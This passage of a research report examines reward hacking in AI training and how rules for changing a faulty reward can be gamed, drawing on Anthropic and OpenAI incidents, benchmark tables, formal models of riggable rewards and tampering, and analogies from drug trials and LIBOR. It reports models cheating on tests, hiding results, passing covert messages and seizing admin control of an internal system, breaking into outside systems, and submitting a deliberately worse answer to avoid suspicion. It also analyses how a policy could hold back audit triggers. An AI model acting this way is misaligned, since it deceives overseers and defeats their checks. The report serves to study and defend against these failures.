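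However, the trained model appeared aligned when a test had no obvious grader. Qi and colleagues also found no evidence that it sabotaged research, unlike the model in the 2025 study. They compared it with the model it was trained from, which had also had less reinforcement learning overall. To isolate the effect of the hackable rewards, they would need a third model with the same amount of training in sound environments. Several of Anthropic's released models provide a rough substitute, and none of them misbehaved to the same degree in the same simulations.

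### Environments repaired or removed during training

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two odd behaviors that the company noticed in February 2026 while training its commercial model Claude Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

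Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a copy of the model saved before it learned these habits, and changed the environments before resuming. This works only if developers notice the problem soon enough and have kept a copy from before it began. Anthropic doesn't report how often the two habits appeared afterwards.

By spring, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. It also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. Rewarding or penalising that text could teach a model to hide its reasoning. In April, the company therefore froze all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system.

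During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings. Each one had to be repaired and pass a new review before it could be used in another training run. This procedure is closer to a change rule than anything in the GPT-4o or goblin cases. But human reviewers could overrule the automatic monitors and sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in training longer. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, but that account does not include them.

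*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an outside critique from Redwood Research, suggests that a simple audit of 100 random samples of exactly what the reward procedure received would probably have caught the chain-of-thought error, which affected 8% of environments. If each sample has an 8% chance of showing the error, the chance that all 100 miss it is about 0.02%. The critique's account of what went wrong inside the company is admittedly speculative.

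According to Rogero's account, a different failure occurred at OpenAI, where models in training exploited an internal software management system for more than two months to pass messages to one another, and later gained administrative control of it. OpenAI found out when the system crashed in early July 2026. It revoked the models' access, repaired the weaknesses and continued training without going back to an earlier copy. Within days, the models found a new way to communicate through the same system. The repairs had not removed the models' learned tendency to look for loopholes, much as in the simulations where researchers patched one rule after another.

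Both companies later suspended parts of their training for security reasons. OpenAI did so after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in August. Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks and resumed most of its reinforcement learning after adding a monitor. Anthropic's pause resembles switching off one kind of task, which researchers have hardly tested, but the company did not report how the pause affected what its models learned.

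System cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, can contain less detail about such repairs. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6, another Claude model summarised several hundred thousand transcripts from training and rated how concerning each was. The most common problems included misrepresenting the results of software tools and taking more drastic action than the task required. The review lists many kinds of misbehaviour, but it doesn't give rates or identify any environments that Anthropic repaired or removed as a result.

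### Current rates of reward hacking

In separate tests reported in the same system card, the rate of reward hacking depended strongly on the task. The last figure in the table comes from METR, an independent evaluator, as cited by Rogero.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.6 | Hacking rate |
|---|---|
| Difficult coding problems that earlier models often hacked | 0% |
| Impossible coding tasks, with an instruction not to hack | 23% |
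| Impossible coding tasks, without that instruction | 50% |
| An early version of the MirrorCode tasks | About 80% |

Anthropic took the first set of problems from its training distribution, so the 0% result may partly reflect training on similar tasks. On the impossible tasks, a model can only give up or cheat, so these tasks reveal tendencies that solvable problems may hide.

Even tests with the same description may not be comparable across system cards. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of the later card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's rates on impossible coding problems as 37.5% without the instruction and 20.0% with it. It lists Opus 4.6 at 45.0% and 37.5%, while that model's own card lists 50% and 23%. With the instruction, the newer model therefore improves on Opus 4.6 by 17.5 percentage points using the summary's figure, or by 3 using the figure in Opus 4.6's own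 card.

A common outside test avoids this problem. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public tracker that includes a reward-hacking benchmark. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* report these results:

| Model | Developer | Hacking rate |
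|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. The benchmark has 25 scenarios, so choosing different ones could change the rates considerably, but probably not enough to explain a gap as wide as 4% to 50%. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and has published a conflict-of-interest policy, though it also runs private evaluations for AI companies.

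Gray Swan recommends aiming for a hacking rate very close to zero because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. If each opportunity carried an independent 0.8% chance of a hack, an agent would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At 4.1%, the chance would be over 98%.

Other tests suggest that the problem persists. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the British government's AI Security Institute reports that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models did not reliably report having done so. Greater capability does not have a consistent effect. Rogero cites two comparisons in which more capable models generally hacked more, with exceptions for GPT models in one and Claude models in the other. In a third comparison he cites, more capable models hacked less.

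These rates describe finished models, so readers can't tell from a low rate whether the developer repaired its rewards, filtered its data or trained the model in some other way to avoid cheating.

### Selection, missing comparisons and unpublished thresholds

Companies can report only the failures they notice, and they choose which of those to publish. Anthropic published its account of the February rollback in August, after its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests and while the company was under pressure to explain its safeguards. Outsiders don't know how many similar failures remain unpublished, so they can't infer from the known cases how often proxies fail in commercial training. Better monitoring also uncovers more faults, so a company that flags 10% of its environments may have better environments than one that flags 1%.

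The accounts also rarely include the comparison runs needed to identify a cause. OpenAI named three changes that may have contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. Testing every combination would take eight training runs, and the company reports no such test. In the goblin case, a run without the Nerdy reward would have shown how much of the increase came from that reward and how much from creature words already in the training data. The developers of Qwen3-Coder-Next, a Chinese coding model, did compare training with and without a system that blocked reward hacking. Rogero reproduces their results and treats them as some evidence that successful cheating reinforces itself.

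Without such comparisons, a company may have to revise its first explanation. In July 2026, Anthropic described the break-ins by its models as closer to operational failures, partly because the models had repeatedly written that they believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded in September that the models had been reckless and biased in their reasoning. It found no single cause of the biased reasoning in its training, and the rate of such reasoning did not rise during the reinforcement learning runs it examined. OpenAI likewise called its explanation of the GPT-4o failure, published a week after the release, an early assessment.

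None of these accounts gives a numerical threshold for withdrawing a reward, rolling back a run or removing an environment, so outsiders can't check whether a company acted when it had planned to or decided what counted as serious only after seeing the results.

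## How a change of reward can be manipulated

Any trigger for changing a faulty proxy depends on evidence that both the policy and the developers can influence, because the policy produces the outputs being checked and the developers choose which checks count.

### When an agent can influence which reward it gets

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse an agent that learns what its reward function is while already trying to earn the reward. The agent's history is the full sequence of its actions and observations. A reward-learning process assigns each complete history a probability distribution over reward functions. The agent maximises

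Σ_h P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R(h)

Here P(h | π) is the probability that policy π leads to history h, P(R | h) is the probability that the process selects reward function R given that history, and R(h) is the reward that R assigns to it. The agent can raise this total by getting more reward under a given reward function, or by making the process more likely to select a reward function that assigns high rewards.

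The process is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever the agent does. It is uninfluenceable, which is a stronger condition, if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) for each possible environment μ such that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The history then matters only as evidence about the environment.

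In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either reveals the same fact. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing the parent. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because the odds are the same whichever parent the child asks. But it is still influenceable, because the choice of parent determines the career whenever the two would disagree.

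Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of environments has the same expected reward function after every history. The two processes therefore have the same best policies.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and before the toss the agent can change its reward so that it earns a point when its opponent wins. This swap leaves the odds of being rewarded for a white or a black victory at 50% each, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

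A riggable process can lead an agent to avoid learning. In a small grid world, reaching a pile of money gives a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, reaching a stethoscope gives 1 under the doctor reward function, and every step subtracts 0.1. Either parent would say "doctor" if asked, and the agent can predict this. Until it asks, however, the process gives each reward function a probability of one half. Asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope takes three steps, for a total reward of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The agent expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 from going straight to the money, so it never asks, and it gets −0.1 under the doctor reward function.

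Armstrong and colleagues propose using the reward function that the process would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed default policy, such as walking straight to the mother. The agent then has no reason to avoid the question, so it goes directly to the stethoscope and earns a reward of 0.9.

Making the reward function uninfluenceable removes the policy's incentive to steer which function is chosen, but it doesn't make the chosen function a good one. For example, a permanent reward for users' thumbs-up is uninfluenceable because nothing the policy does can change which reward applies, but it still encourages flattery.

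### Tampering with the reward function or its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal diagrams to work out when an agent gains from interfering with its reward. An agent can gain by changing its reward function only if a causal path runs from its actions, through the function, to the reward it is maximising. Even when there is such a path, the diagram alone doesn't prove that the agent will gain.

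An agent can tamper with its reward function, including the feedback that updates it, or with the function's inputs. A self-driving car would tamper with the inputs if it used a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination. Padding an answer to earn more reward is reward hacking but not tampering, because it leaves the function and its inputs intact.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the first kind with a grid world in which the user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function pays for rocks. Passing the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the reward for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. Different designs lead to different behaviour:

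| What the agent maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| The reward it will actually receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Its current reward function, taking into account that a later change would alter its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Its current reward function, as if that function would never change | Doesn't avoid the user, is corrected, and collects diamonds |
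| The user's intended reward, which it treats as an unknown fact | Visits the user to learn the reward, then collects diamonds |
| The reward function that would have resulted from a fixed safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The last three designs all depend on certain assumptions, including that the reward function or the user's feedback affects the world only through the agent's actions. An agent that treats the intended reward as an unknown fact also needs an accurate model of how reliable the user's feedback is, or it may ignore a valid correction.

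To prevent tampering with inputs, developers can base the reward on the agent's whole history or on its beliefs about the world. An agent that sticks a picture of a diamond on its camera still knows that the diamond is fake. But the reward function then has to interpret those beliefs correctly, and the agent's observations have to reveal whether it has done the task.

### Triggers that a policy can hold back or set off

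A trigger that depends on the policy's outputs is riggable, because the policy's behaviour affects which reward function is used. Suppose training has 100 stages, and the developers will repair the proxy after any stage in which more than 30% of answers are padded. As in the earlier example, careful answers have a proxy score of 0.7 and a true reward of 1.0, while padded answers have a proxy score of 0.9 and a true reward of 0.2. The repair lowers the proxy score of padded answers to 0.2.

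| Behaviour | Total of the stages' mean proxy scores | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only careful answers | 70.0 | 1.00 |
| Only padded answers in the first stage, then only careful ones | 70.2 | 0.99 |
| 30% padded answers in every stage | 76.0 | 0.76 |

A policy that maximises its total score would therefore keep padding at the limit and prevent the repair. The trigger still avoids most of the damage, since without it the policy would pad every answer and the mean true reward would be 0.2.

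The incentive reverses if the new proxy gives higher rewards. If it gives every answer its true reward, careful answers score 1.0, and the policy gains by padding every answer in the first stage to trigger the change, for a total of 0.9 + 99 × 1.0 = 99.9. Adding a constant to a fixed reward doesn't affect which policy is best, but adding one to the replacement reward can affect whether triggering the change increases the total reward.

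Ordinary training of language models gives little direct incentive for either strategy. The algorithm usually credits each answer only with its own score, so an answer that delays a repair gets no credit for the high scores of later answers. This resembles the design that ignores future changes to the reward function. Developers should avoid training on long tasks that continue across a change of proxy, because the policy could then be rewarded for influencing the change.

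A trigger can also fail without any planning by the policy, because training keeps reinforcing any exploit that doesn't set it off.

The policy can't influence some triggers for a change of reward. Developers can rescore a stored set of answers to detect a change in the judge, and nothing the policy writes affects the result. They can also use a pilot run to choose the step at which the main run will change its proxy, which is similar to basing the reward on a default policy. But the chosen step may be wrong, since the onset of hacking varied widely between real runs of the same recipe in the experiments by Deng and colleagues. A pilot run also can't reveal an exploit that emerges only in the main run.

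Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. To make a rule uninfluenceable, developers must settle far more in advance. A rule that responds to newly discovered exploits can't be fully isolated from the policy that reveals them.

### Whether models act on what they believe the grader rewards

The worst cases above assume that the policy plans around the change, which requires it to know roughly what triggers the change and to give up some reward now to earn more later. Everitt and colleagues describe what a reward-maximising agent would do, but training doesn't necessarily produce such an agent. A model may have learned habits that earned reward without representing the reward process.

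In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' behaviour depends on their beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. They took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training, and trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, to change its beliefs. For one version, the documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. For the other, they stated the reverse.

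In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a programming task. A copy from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

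The researchers also tested conflicts over harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, copies of the model from later in training sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When two of these other authorities conflicted, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little over training. This suggests that reinforcement learning made the model more responsive to the grader in particular.

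Training that rewarded hacking had a similar effect. In one style test, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version was trained to please, but the version trained to please the user still sided slightly with the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The evidence of a trend over training comes from a single run and mostly short tasks. They also had to refine the documents and training recipe extensively, so a failure to find reward-seeking in another model would be hard to interpret.

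*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models more likely to satisfy a task's wording while defeating its purpose, but it is hard to tell whether the trained models think more about such shortcuts or only write down more of their thinking. Højmark and colleagues cite results from a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, the monitor detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. They also cite earlier experiments on models that interfere with the reward process itself.

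Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Højmark and colleagues also cite, contains the closest example to holding back a trigger. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. To hold back a trigger, a policy would likewise have to keep a result below the level that would attract attention.

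Even so, the belief experiments tested only whether models follow what they think the grader currently rewards, not whether a model would give up reward in one stage of training to keep a lenient proxy for later stages. Developers have good reason to expect policies to respond to known grading criteria, but much less evidence that policies plan around a future change of reward.

### Choosing the metric after seeing the results

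Developers can manipulate a change of reward without falsifying anything by choosing which measurements count after seeing the results. Suppose a change has no effect, and they compare the policy before and after it on five metrics at four possible stopping points. If each of the 20 comparisons had an independent 5% chance of showing a significant gain by luck, at least one would do so 64% of the time. If they needed only one of the five metrics to rise at all, they would find one 97% of the time, even at a single stopping point. Real metrics tend to move together, which lowers these chances, but a long list still gives developers many results to choose from.

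Trying several repairs and picking the one that scores best creates a similar problem. If four repairs are equally good and the test has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will overstate that repair's true quality by about 2 points on average.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives a real example from a comparison of methods for stabilising the training of a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only a few of its many subnetworks for each token. The main methods compared were GSPO, which changes how the algorithm weights whole answers, and COMBO, which combines several stabilising techniques.

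| Metric and budget | Winner |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out problems at step 40 | COMBO |
| Highest training reward within 100 steps | GSPO |
| Variety of outputs sustained during training | GSPO |

COMBO ranked only fourth on training reward, partly because the log used for that ranking ended near step 49. A developer could therefore have presented COMBO as the winner or as mediocre, using only accurate numbers, by choosing which metric and stretch of training to count. Held-out accuracy is a better guide than training reward to what the model can do.

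The stopping rule also affected the result. Verma's rule stopped the COMBO run when the variety of its outputs fell too low, although its held-out accuracy was still rising. Verma resumed the run, and its accuracy later reached 65.3%, above the required 61%. Verma now recommends basing such decisions on held-out accuracy once a stabilising method has been shown to work. The advice is sensible, but it replaces a rule after that rule had stopped a promising run. An outsider who saw only the final report couldn't tell whether the change was justified or just convenient.

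Other choices changed the results even more. One trained model's 16.7-point gain became a 23.6-point loss when Verma allowed it to reason before answering. In another comparison, training raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt by about two points but lowered the share solved at least once in 64 attempts by about three points.

These cases, all from experiments by one practitioner, Verma, show how much the choice of metric can change a conclusion, but not how often AI developers exploit that choice. Verma also rechecked some earlier claims against a stricter standard for random variation. One still held, one became stronger, and Verma withdrew a third, which had relied on a single training run. This is reassuring about Verma's openness, but the sample is too small and self-selected to estimate how common such problems are in the field.

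Measuring selective reporting requires a record of what developers planned to report. In medicine, researchers can compare published trials with their registered plans. The company accounts in the previous section contain no such plans for changing a reward. In the GPT-4o case, a rule written beforehand could have settled whether to base the launch decision on the users' reactions or the experts' doubts.

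### Fixed rules, discretion and surprise audits

A fixed, public rule for changing the reward makes it harder for developers to choose a favourable metric or postpone a change, but a strategic policy can use the rule to work out which behaviour to avoid. If the developers decide case by case, the policy has less information to plan with, but the developers can act on whichever evidence suits them.

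Experience with inspecting people suggests that predictable checks can be easier to evade. In a trial of enforcement against illegal hake sales, *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) found that vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often under frequent, predictable inspections as under any other regime. These inspections gave vendors the most opportunity to learn the schedule. Training also gives a policy many opportunities to adapt, although a policy adapts through rewards and not by watching for inspectors.

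Hidden inspections may catch more offenders than visible ones but deter fewer people. *Visible or Covert?* (2026) explains this tradeoff for plainclothes and uniformed ticket inspectors on public transport. Passengers can avoid uniformed inspectors, but seeing them also discourages fare evasion.

Inspectors can get some of both benefits by announcing how likely an inspection is but not when it will happen. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer inspections than time periods and an opponent who can count them. If the inspector can commit to the best random strategy, the opponent obeys the rules while inspections remain. An AI developer should therefore not use a fixed number of audits that can run out before training ends.

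The actual dates must also stay secret, because publishing them removes the surprise even if the auditor chose them at random. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) distinguishes a random schedule whose dates the audited party knows from one where only the probabilities are public.

Random audits can deter even a policy that doesn't plan, as long as they affect its reward. Suppose a careful answer scores 0.7 and a padded answer scores 0.9, but an audit lowers the padded answer's score to −0.3. If developers audit more than one answer in six, padded answers score lower on average than careful ones. But the audit is then part of the training reward, so the policy may learn to fool it. Developers who want to keep the audit as a held-out measure can use it only to decide whether to change the proxy.

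Developers can select answers for audit after the policy has written them, so the policy can't behave well only when an audit is coming. A special test is easier to recognise. For example, when Højmark and colleagues put conflicting preferences directly in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and followed the user's preference.

Auditing at random times doesn't help against a policy that always stays at or just below a known threshold. In the earlier 100-stage example, a policy with exactly 30% padded answers would pass every audit. Hiding the threshold works better. Suppose the developers draw it at random between 0 and 30% before training. For a policy that keeps its share of padding constant until the repair, the share that maximises its expected score falls from 30% to about 15%. The expected true reward rises from 0.76 to 0.94, but the policy still gains from some padding.

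If only the developers know the threshold, they could change it after seeing the results. To prevent this, they could deposit the threshold and the audit dates with an outside party before training and publish everything else. Given the current evidence, this seems better than giving developers broad discretion, because they can choose a convenient metric in any run, while it is less clear that policies plan around triggers.

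Even the outside party's copy has to stay out of the training data. The experiments by Højmark and colleagues worked because models can learn from training documents what a grader rewards. A published change rule could reach a later model in the same way. Developers should therefore assume that the policy knows the public part of the rule, and they should draw new secret values for each run.

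## How medicine, finance and regulators fix changes in advance

Medical researchers, financial regulators and makers of medical software plan midcourse changes in ways that make them hard to manipulate. Nobody designed these procedures for AI training, but some have been in use for decades, and researchers have measured how often people ignore one of them.

### Adaptive trials and repeated looks at the data

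A clinical trial compares a treatment with an alternative, such as a placebo, on outcomes that researchers choose before the trial starts. The main one is called the primary outcome, or primary endpoint. In an adaptive trial, researchers can change the design partway through. ECA Academy's *ICH E20 Draft Guideline on Adaptive Design for Clinical Trials* defines an adaptive design as one with "prospectively planned modifications" based on data from the trial's own participants. For example, researchers might plan to drop the weaker of two doses once half the patients have finished, or to recruit more patients at that point if the result is promising but uncertain.

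Looking at the results early creates a statistical problem. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers test for an effect five times at equal intervals, stopping as soon as a result is significant at the 5% level. They will wrongly find an effect in about 14% of such trials. To keep the total at 5%, they can set stricter thresholds in advance. Two standard methods carry the names of the statisticians who devised them:

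| Look at the data | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| Second | 5% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| Third | 5% | 1.6% | 0.84% |
| Fourth | 5% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Fifth | 5% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Total chance of a false positive | 14% | 5% | 5% |

The O'Brien–Fleming thresholds make it very hard to stop early but leave the final test almost as easy to pass as in an ordinary trial. A later method fixes in advance only how quickly the trial uses up its 5% allowance for false positives as data come in. Researchers can then reschedule the interim analyses, as long as the results don't influence the timing.

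Many large trials also have an independent data monitoring committee, usually made up of doctors and at least one statistician with no stake in the result. The committee sees the results for each treatment group while the trial is running, but the doctors treating the patients and the company's trial staff generally don't. It follows a written charter and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. This makes it harder for a company to stop when the results happen to look good, and it keeps doctors from treating patients differently because they think they know which treatment is working better.

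A planned change to a trial can reveal its early results. If the number of extra patients depends on how strong those results are, anyone who knows the rule and the new recruitment target can estimate them. ECA Academy's *FDA´s Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials* therefore suggests withholding the new target from trial sites and telling them only that recruitment hasn't reached it. AI developers have a similar reason to hide the threshold that triggers a planned change from the policy being trained.

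The rules for adaptive trials are still developing. In June 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug regulators, endorsed a draft guideline, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). According to pharmaphorum's *On the ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) for adaptive clinical trials*, the draft covers false positives, estimates of how well a treatment works, and the integrity of the trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its own copy in September 2025, marked "not for implementation". Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports that drug companies objected to having to justify adaptive designs more thoroughly than ordinary ones.

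AI developers who repeatedly check a held-out measure during training face the same false-alarm problem, but they can't copy the medical thresholds directly. Each look in a trial adds new patients to the old ones, so successive results overlap. A policy changes between checks, so developers need fresh answers from it each time, and the results overlap much less. Five independent checks at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm 23% of the time, compared with 14% in the trial. Developers may also want to accept more false alarms than a drug trial does, because a needless pause in training may do less harm than continuing on a broken proxy. Trials often require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

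The larger difference is that a drug doesn't adapt to the endpoint, even when the endpoint is misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial stopped testing two of these drugs in 1989 because more patients were dying on them than on placebo. The heartbeat measure was a bad proxy, but its error stayed the same size during the trial because the drugs didn't change. A model does change during training, so an error that was harmless at one check can be serious by the next. Developers therefore need to check more often than investigators in a drug trial would, and to look for kinds of failure they haven't listed.

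### Silent changes to registered outcomes

Laws in the United States and many other countries require researchers to register a trial's outcomes before it begins, so that they can't later pick the ones that turned out well. Researchers may still change outcomes for good reasons, but CONSORT, a widely used set of reporting guidelines, requires them to declare and explain each change in the published article.

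*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this works. The researchers examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals, all listed as CONSORT endorsers, published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each article with the pre-trial protocol or, if that wasn't public, with the registry entry. They counted declared changes as correct reporting.

Of the 67 trials, 58 had undeclared discrepancies between their planned and reported outcomes. The articles omitted 19 of the 97 planned primary outcomes and 367 of the 818 planned secondary outcomes, or 42% of the total. They also included 365 undeclared new outcomes, about 5.4 per trial. Only about 14% of all added outcomes were declared as new.

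Goldacre and colleagues then sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, some only online, with a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. Both said they lacked the space to report all planned outcomes, although both published articles that reported unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* also said it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, and that interested readers could compare the documents for themselves. This comparison took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial.

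The study had no comparison group of unregistered trials, so it doesn't show that registration is useless, and the researchers could count the changes only because the plans had been registered. The researchers didn't judge why trial authors had switched outcomes or whether the switches altered a trial's conclusions. They do cite a review of earlier work in which eight studies had looked at the effect on statistical significance, and in half the trials switching favoured significant results.

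Publishing the full plan before a trial starts may help. In the *New England Journal*, 86% of trials had a public protocol from before they started, and the journal correctly reported 96% of primary outcomes. The corresponding figures were 54% and 82% for *JAMA*, and 13% and 71% for *The Lancet*. The other two journals had no such protocols and correctly reported 44% and 25% of primary outcomes. But five journals are too few to establish a cause, and the pattern doesn't hold for secondary outcomes, where the *New England Journal* correctly reported only 47%.

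AI developers who publish a change rule need someone with the time to check that they follow it and the power to act if they don't. They also need a single official version of the rule. In one trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol, so the trial team could have claimed to follow whichever set suited them. Checking a training run would be harder than checking a trial, because medical articles are public, whereas the logs that show what happened to a reward stay inside the company.

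### The replacement of LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was a proxy for the interest rate at which large banks could borrow from one another. A panel of banks submitted estimates every working day, and lenders used the published averages to set payments on loans, mortgages and derivatives. After the 2008 financial crisis, banks borrowed so little from one another that their submissions depended heavily on judgement. Traders at several banks had also persuaded colleagues to skew their submissions to profit from contracts tied to LIBOR. In the FCA's *Announcements on the end of LIBOR*, the governor of the Bank of England says the effort to end reliance on the rate began in 2017.

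The first of the replacement's four parts was an official declaration. On 5 March 2021, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced the end of all 35 versions of LIBOR, which covered five currencies and several loan periods (FCA, 2021). Publication of 26 versions would stop. The other nine might continue in an artificial form, but would permanently cease to represent "the underlying market and economic reality" they were meant to measure. The regulator based this on an assessment of what would happen when most of the panel banks left, rather than on a numerical threshold.

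The second part was in the contracts. According to Clifford Chance's *UK FCA announcement on cessation and loss of representativeness* (2021), the declaration counted as an "Index Cessation Event" under standard terms written by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body. Parties that had accepted those terms, over 13,500 according to Mayer Brown's *FCA Announcement Helps LIBOR Transition for Derivatives to Pick Up Speed*, were therefore already committed to the replacement. A declaration that LIBOR was unrepresentative was enough to require the replacement, even if the rate was still published.

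Third, the terms named the replacement, a nearly risk-free overnight rate for each currency. Dollar contracts would switch to SOFR, which is based on actual overnight loans secured by US government debt, and sterling contracts to SONIA, which is based on actual unsecured overnight loans.

The fourth part was a fixed spread. LIBOR was usually higher than these overnight rates because it covered longer loans and the risk that a bank might fail. Switching without an adjustment would have moved money from lenders to borrowers, so ISDA's formula added the median daily gap between the two rates over the previous five years. For three-month dollar LIBOR, the spread was about 0.26 percentage points, so a borrower would pay 5.26% when the new rate was 5%. Reed Smith's *FCA announces the future loss of representativeness for LIBOR benchmarks* explains that the spreads for all five currencies became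 fixed on the day of the announcement. The main dollar versions kept their representative status through 30 June 2023, but rate changes in the intervening two years could not alter the spread.

Each part makes a different kind of manipulation harder:

| Part | Manipulation it guards against |
|---|---|
| Declaration by the regulator | A party to a contract announces that LIBOR has failed, or denies it, depending on which would be profitable |
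| Clause agreed beforehand | A party refuses to switch once it knows that it will lose money |
| Named rate based on transactions | Banks shade their estimates, or the parties argue for whichever new rate favours them |
| Median gap over five years | Traders distort rates shortly before the switch to change the spread |

The median is harder to manipulate than the average. Five years contain about 1,260 working days. If traders managed to widen the gap by 5 percentage points on 20 of those days, the average gap would rise by 0.08 points, almost a third of the dollar spread. The median would move by at most 20 places in the ordered list of 1,260 gaps, which would normally change it very little.

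The banks had some influence over the trigger, because their decision to leave the panels led to the declaration. But the regulator considered making them keep submitting and chose not to. A five-year median also meant they had little to gain by leaving a few months earlier or later.

For contracts without a suitable clause, the regulator proposed a "synthetic" LIBOR, calculated from a forward-looking version of the new rate plus the same fixed spread. Regulated firms couldn't use it in new contracts. The last synthetic versions ended in September 2024.

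AI developers could copy the practice of separating the people who declare a proxy broken from those who gain from the decision, and they could name the replacement in advance. They could also adjust the new proxy's scores so that switching brings no reward. In the earlier 100-stage example, where a policy gained by triggering the change, subtracting 0.3 from every new score would cut the policy's total from 99.9 to 70.2, barely more than the 70.0 for careful answers throughout. The policy would still do better by keeping its padding just below the trigger, so the adjustment removes almost all of the incentive to cause the change but not the incentive to delay it.

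A constant spread was enough for LIBOR because the contracts needed only a rate at about the right level. A training reward has to rank answers correctly, and adding a constant doesn't change the ranking. Regulators also had years to prepare the switch to a replacement that already existed, whereas developers may not know what to replace until they see the exploit.

LIBOR is closer to reward hacking than a drug trial is, because people searched for ways to move the rate. But they usually moved it by hundredths of a percentage point, and each attempt required someone's cooperation and risked a criminal charge. A training algorithm can try thousands of answers an hour, and a replacement proxy is exposed to that search from its first day, so developers can't assume it will last as long as a replacement interest rate.

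### Change plans for AI medical devices

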